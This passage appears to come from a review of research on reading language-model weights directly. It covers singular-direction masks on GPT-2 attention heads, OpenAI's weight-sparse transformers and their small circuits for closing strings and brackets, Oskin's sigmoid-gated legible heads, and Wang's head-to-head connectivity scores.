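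| Task | Directions discarded | Accuracy: masked / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 91% | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 75% / 77% | 86% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 95% | not reported | 33% |

A few directions are therefore enough for much of the first two tasks, but the result on the third is poor. The masks also selected different directions from those with the largest singular values, and matched the model's predictions better than those would have, so a direction's singular value is an unreliable guide to its importance for a task.

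The most detailed example is head 9.6, which helps copy the right name. One of its directions separates names from actions, with average values of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave". Another responds to names in general, and more strongly to the first mention of "Kevin" than to the second. The strongest direction marks the first token of the text. These labels all come from the directions' values on example sentences. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without formal justification, that singular directions match functions, and that the causal role of each direction is still unclear. They do have causal evidence for one pair of directions, because changing their strength reliably switched the model between "he" and "she".

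*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces like the terms above, but doesn't require their directions to be perpendicular and allows more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Training on text selects pieces so that the model needs only a few on any input and keeps its output even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. In the attention layers, the pieces usually span several heads. The researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The pieces add up to the original weights, but finding them takes a lot of data.

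### Training models to be legible

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code. The models contain MLP layers with ordinary activation functions, so multiplying the matrices together is no easier than before, but each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

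To find a circuit for one of 20 small tasks, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss on that task low. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head attends to the position where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

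Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. From this, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it end a flat list with two brackets.

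They also checked the circuits by replacing everything outside a circuit with its average value, which kept the task loss low. Replacing the few parts inside it caused severe damage. They consider this good but imperfect evidence, and think full confidence would need something like Redwood Research's random swaps.

Finding the circuits required task data, although the researchers hope this won't always be necessary. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. With so few connections, someone might be able to trace the circuit from the weights alone. The 6 main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers think that circuit would be hard to follow without examples.

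Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to reach the level of leading models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' internal vectors. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

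Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tried a change that needs much less compute, in models with 125 million parameters. The change passes each head's values through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so that each entry can act as a detector for a feature. Extra penalties in training push the entries to be mostly off and rarely between off and on. A second version combines pairs of detectors into "A and B" or "A and not B".

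Oskin had first tried to make each head's output readable by tying it to the vocabulary, so that it would translate directly into tokens, much like a readable OV table. But the heads learned to write roughly the overall token frequencies in every context and detected nothing. The final design leaves the output matrix unconstrained.

Between 44% and 62% of the value entries became clear detectors of particular contexts. Oskin named them by finding the held-out texts where they are most active, and about half had an obvious meaning, such as business topics or words for people. These names can't be read from the weights alone. The heads are easier to label from examples, but the sigmoid between W_V and W_O means the two no longer multiply into an OV matrix, so path expansion stops at every head, as it does at an MLP layer.

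With one training run each, most of these models performed about as well as an ordinary one on language tests. The clearest drop in performance came from applying the plain sigmoid to all heads. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity (lower is better) rose from 109 to between 146 and 210.

Oskin also built a complete model with logical units in its MLP layers, and split the logit for "worst" after "It was the best of times, it was the" into the contributions of individual heads and units. Named units and heads accounted for about three quarters of the logit, and a unit for superlatives and one for negation were among the largest contributors. This breakdown covers a single run. Removing those units, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits, would be a stronger test of the explanation. Most value entries in the complete model's heads had also become constant,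 so the model is legible mainly in its MLP layers.

### From possible connections to used ones

Wang describes the communication map as showing potential connectivity, not traffic. The weights determine how much of a head's output would reach a later component, but not how often the head produces that output, which positions receive it, or whether other components cancel it. The interference weights in the previous section are an extreme case, since they are real connections that don't help the model.

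A low score can hide an important connection. Only a score of zero is conclusive, because it rules out direct influence between the two heads for every possible text, which no number of test runs could do. The pairs of heads that seem to avoid each other score below chance but above zero, so some information can still pass between them.

Strong connections seem to be used more than random ones. Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. For pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, the correlation between the two neurons' activity on ordinary text typically had a magnitude of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, because both might respond to the same earlier signal. Cutting the connection while leaving both neurons in place would test that directly.

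Running the model also has a limitation, because someone has to choose the texts. Elhelo and Geva could test the heads for capitals because they knew to look for them, and Wang tested the one group of heads that contained a known circuit. The other four groups in GPT-2 small are just as visible in the weights, but we can't tell from their connection scores which task to test them on.
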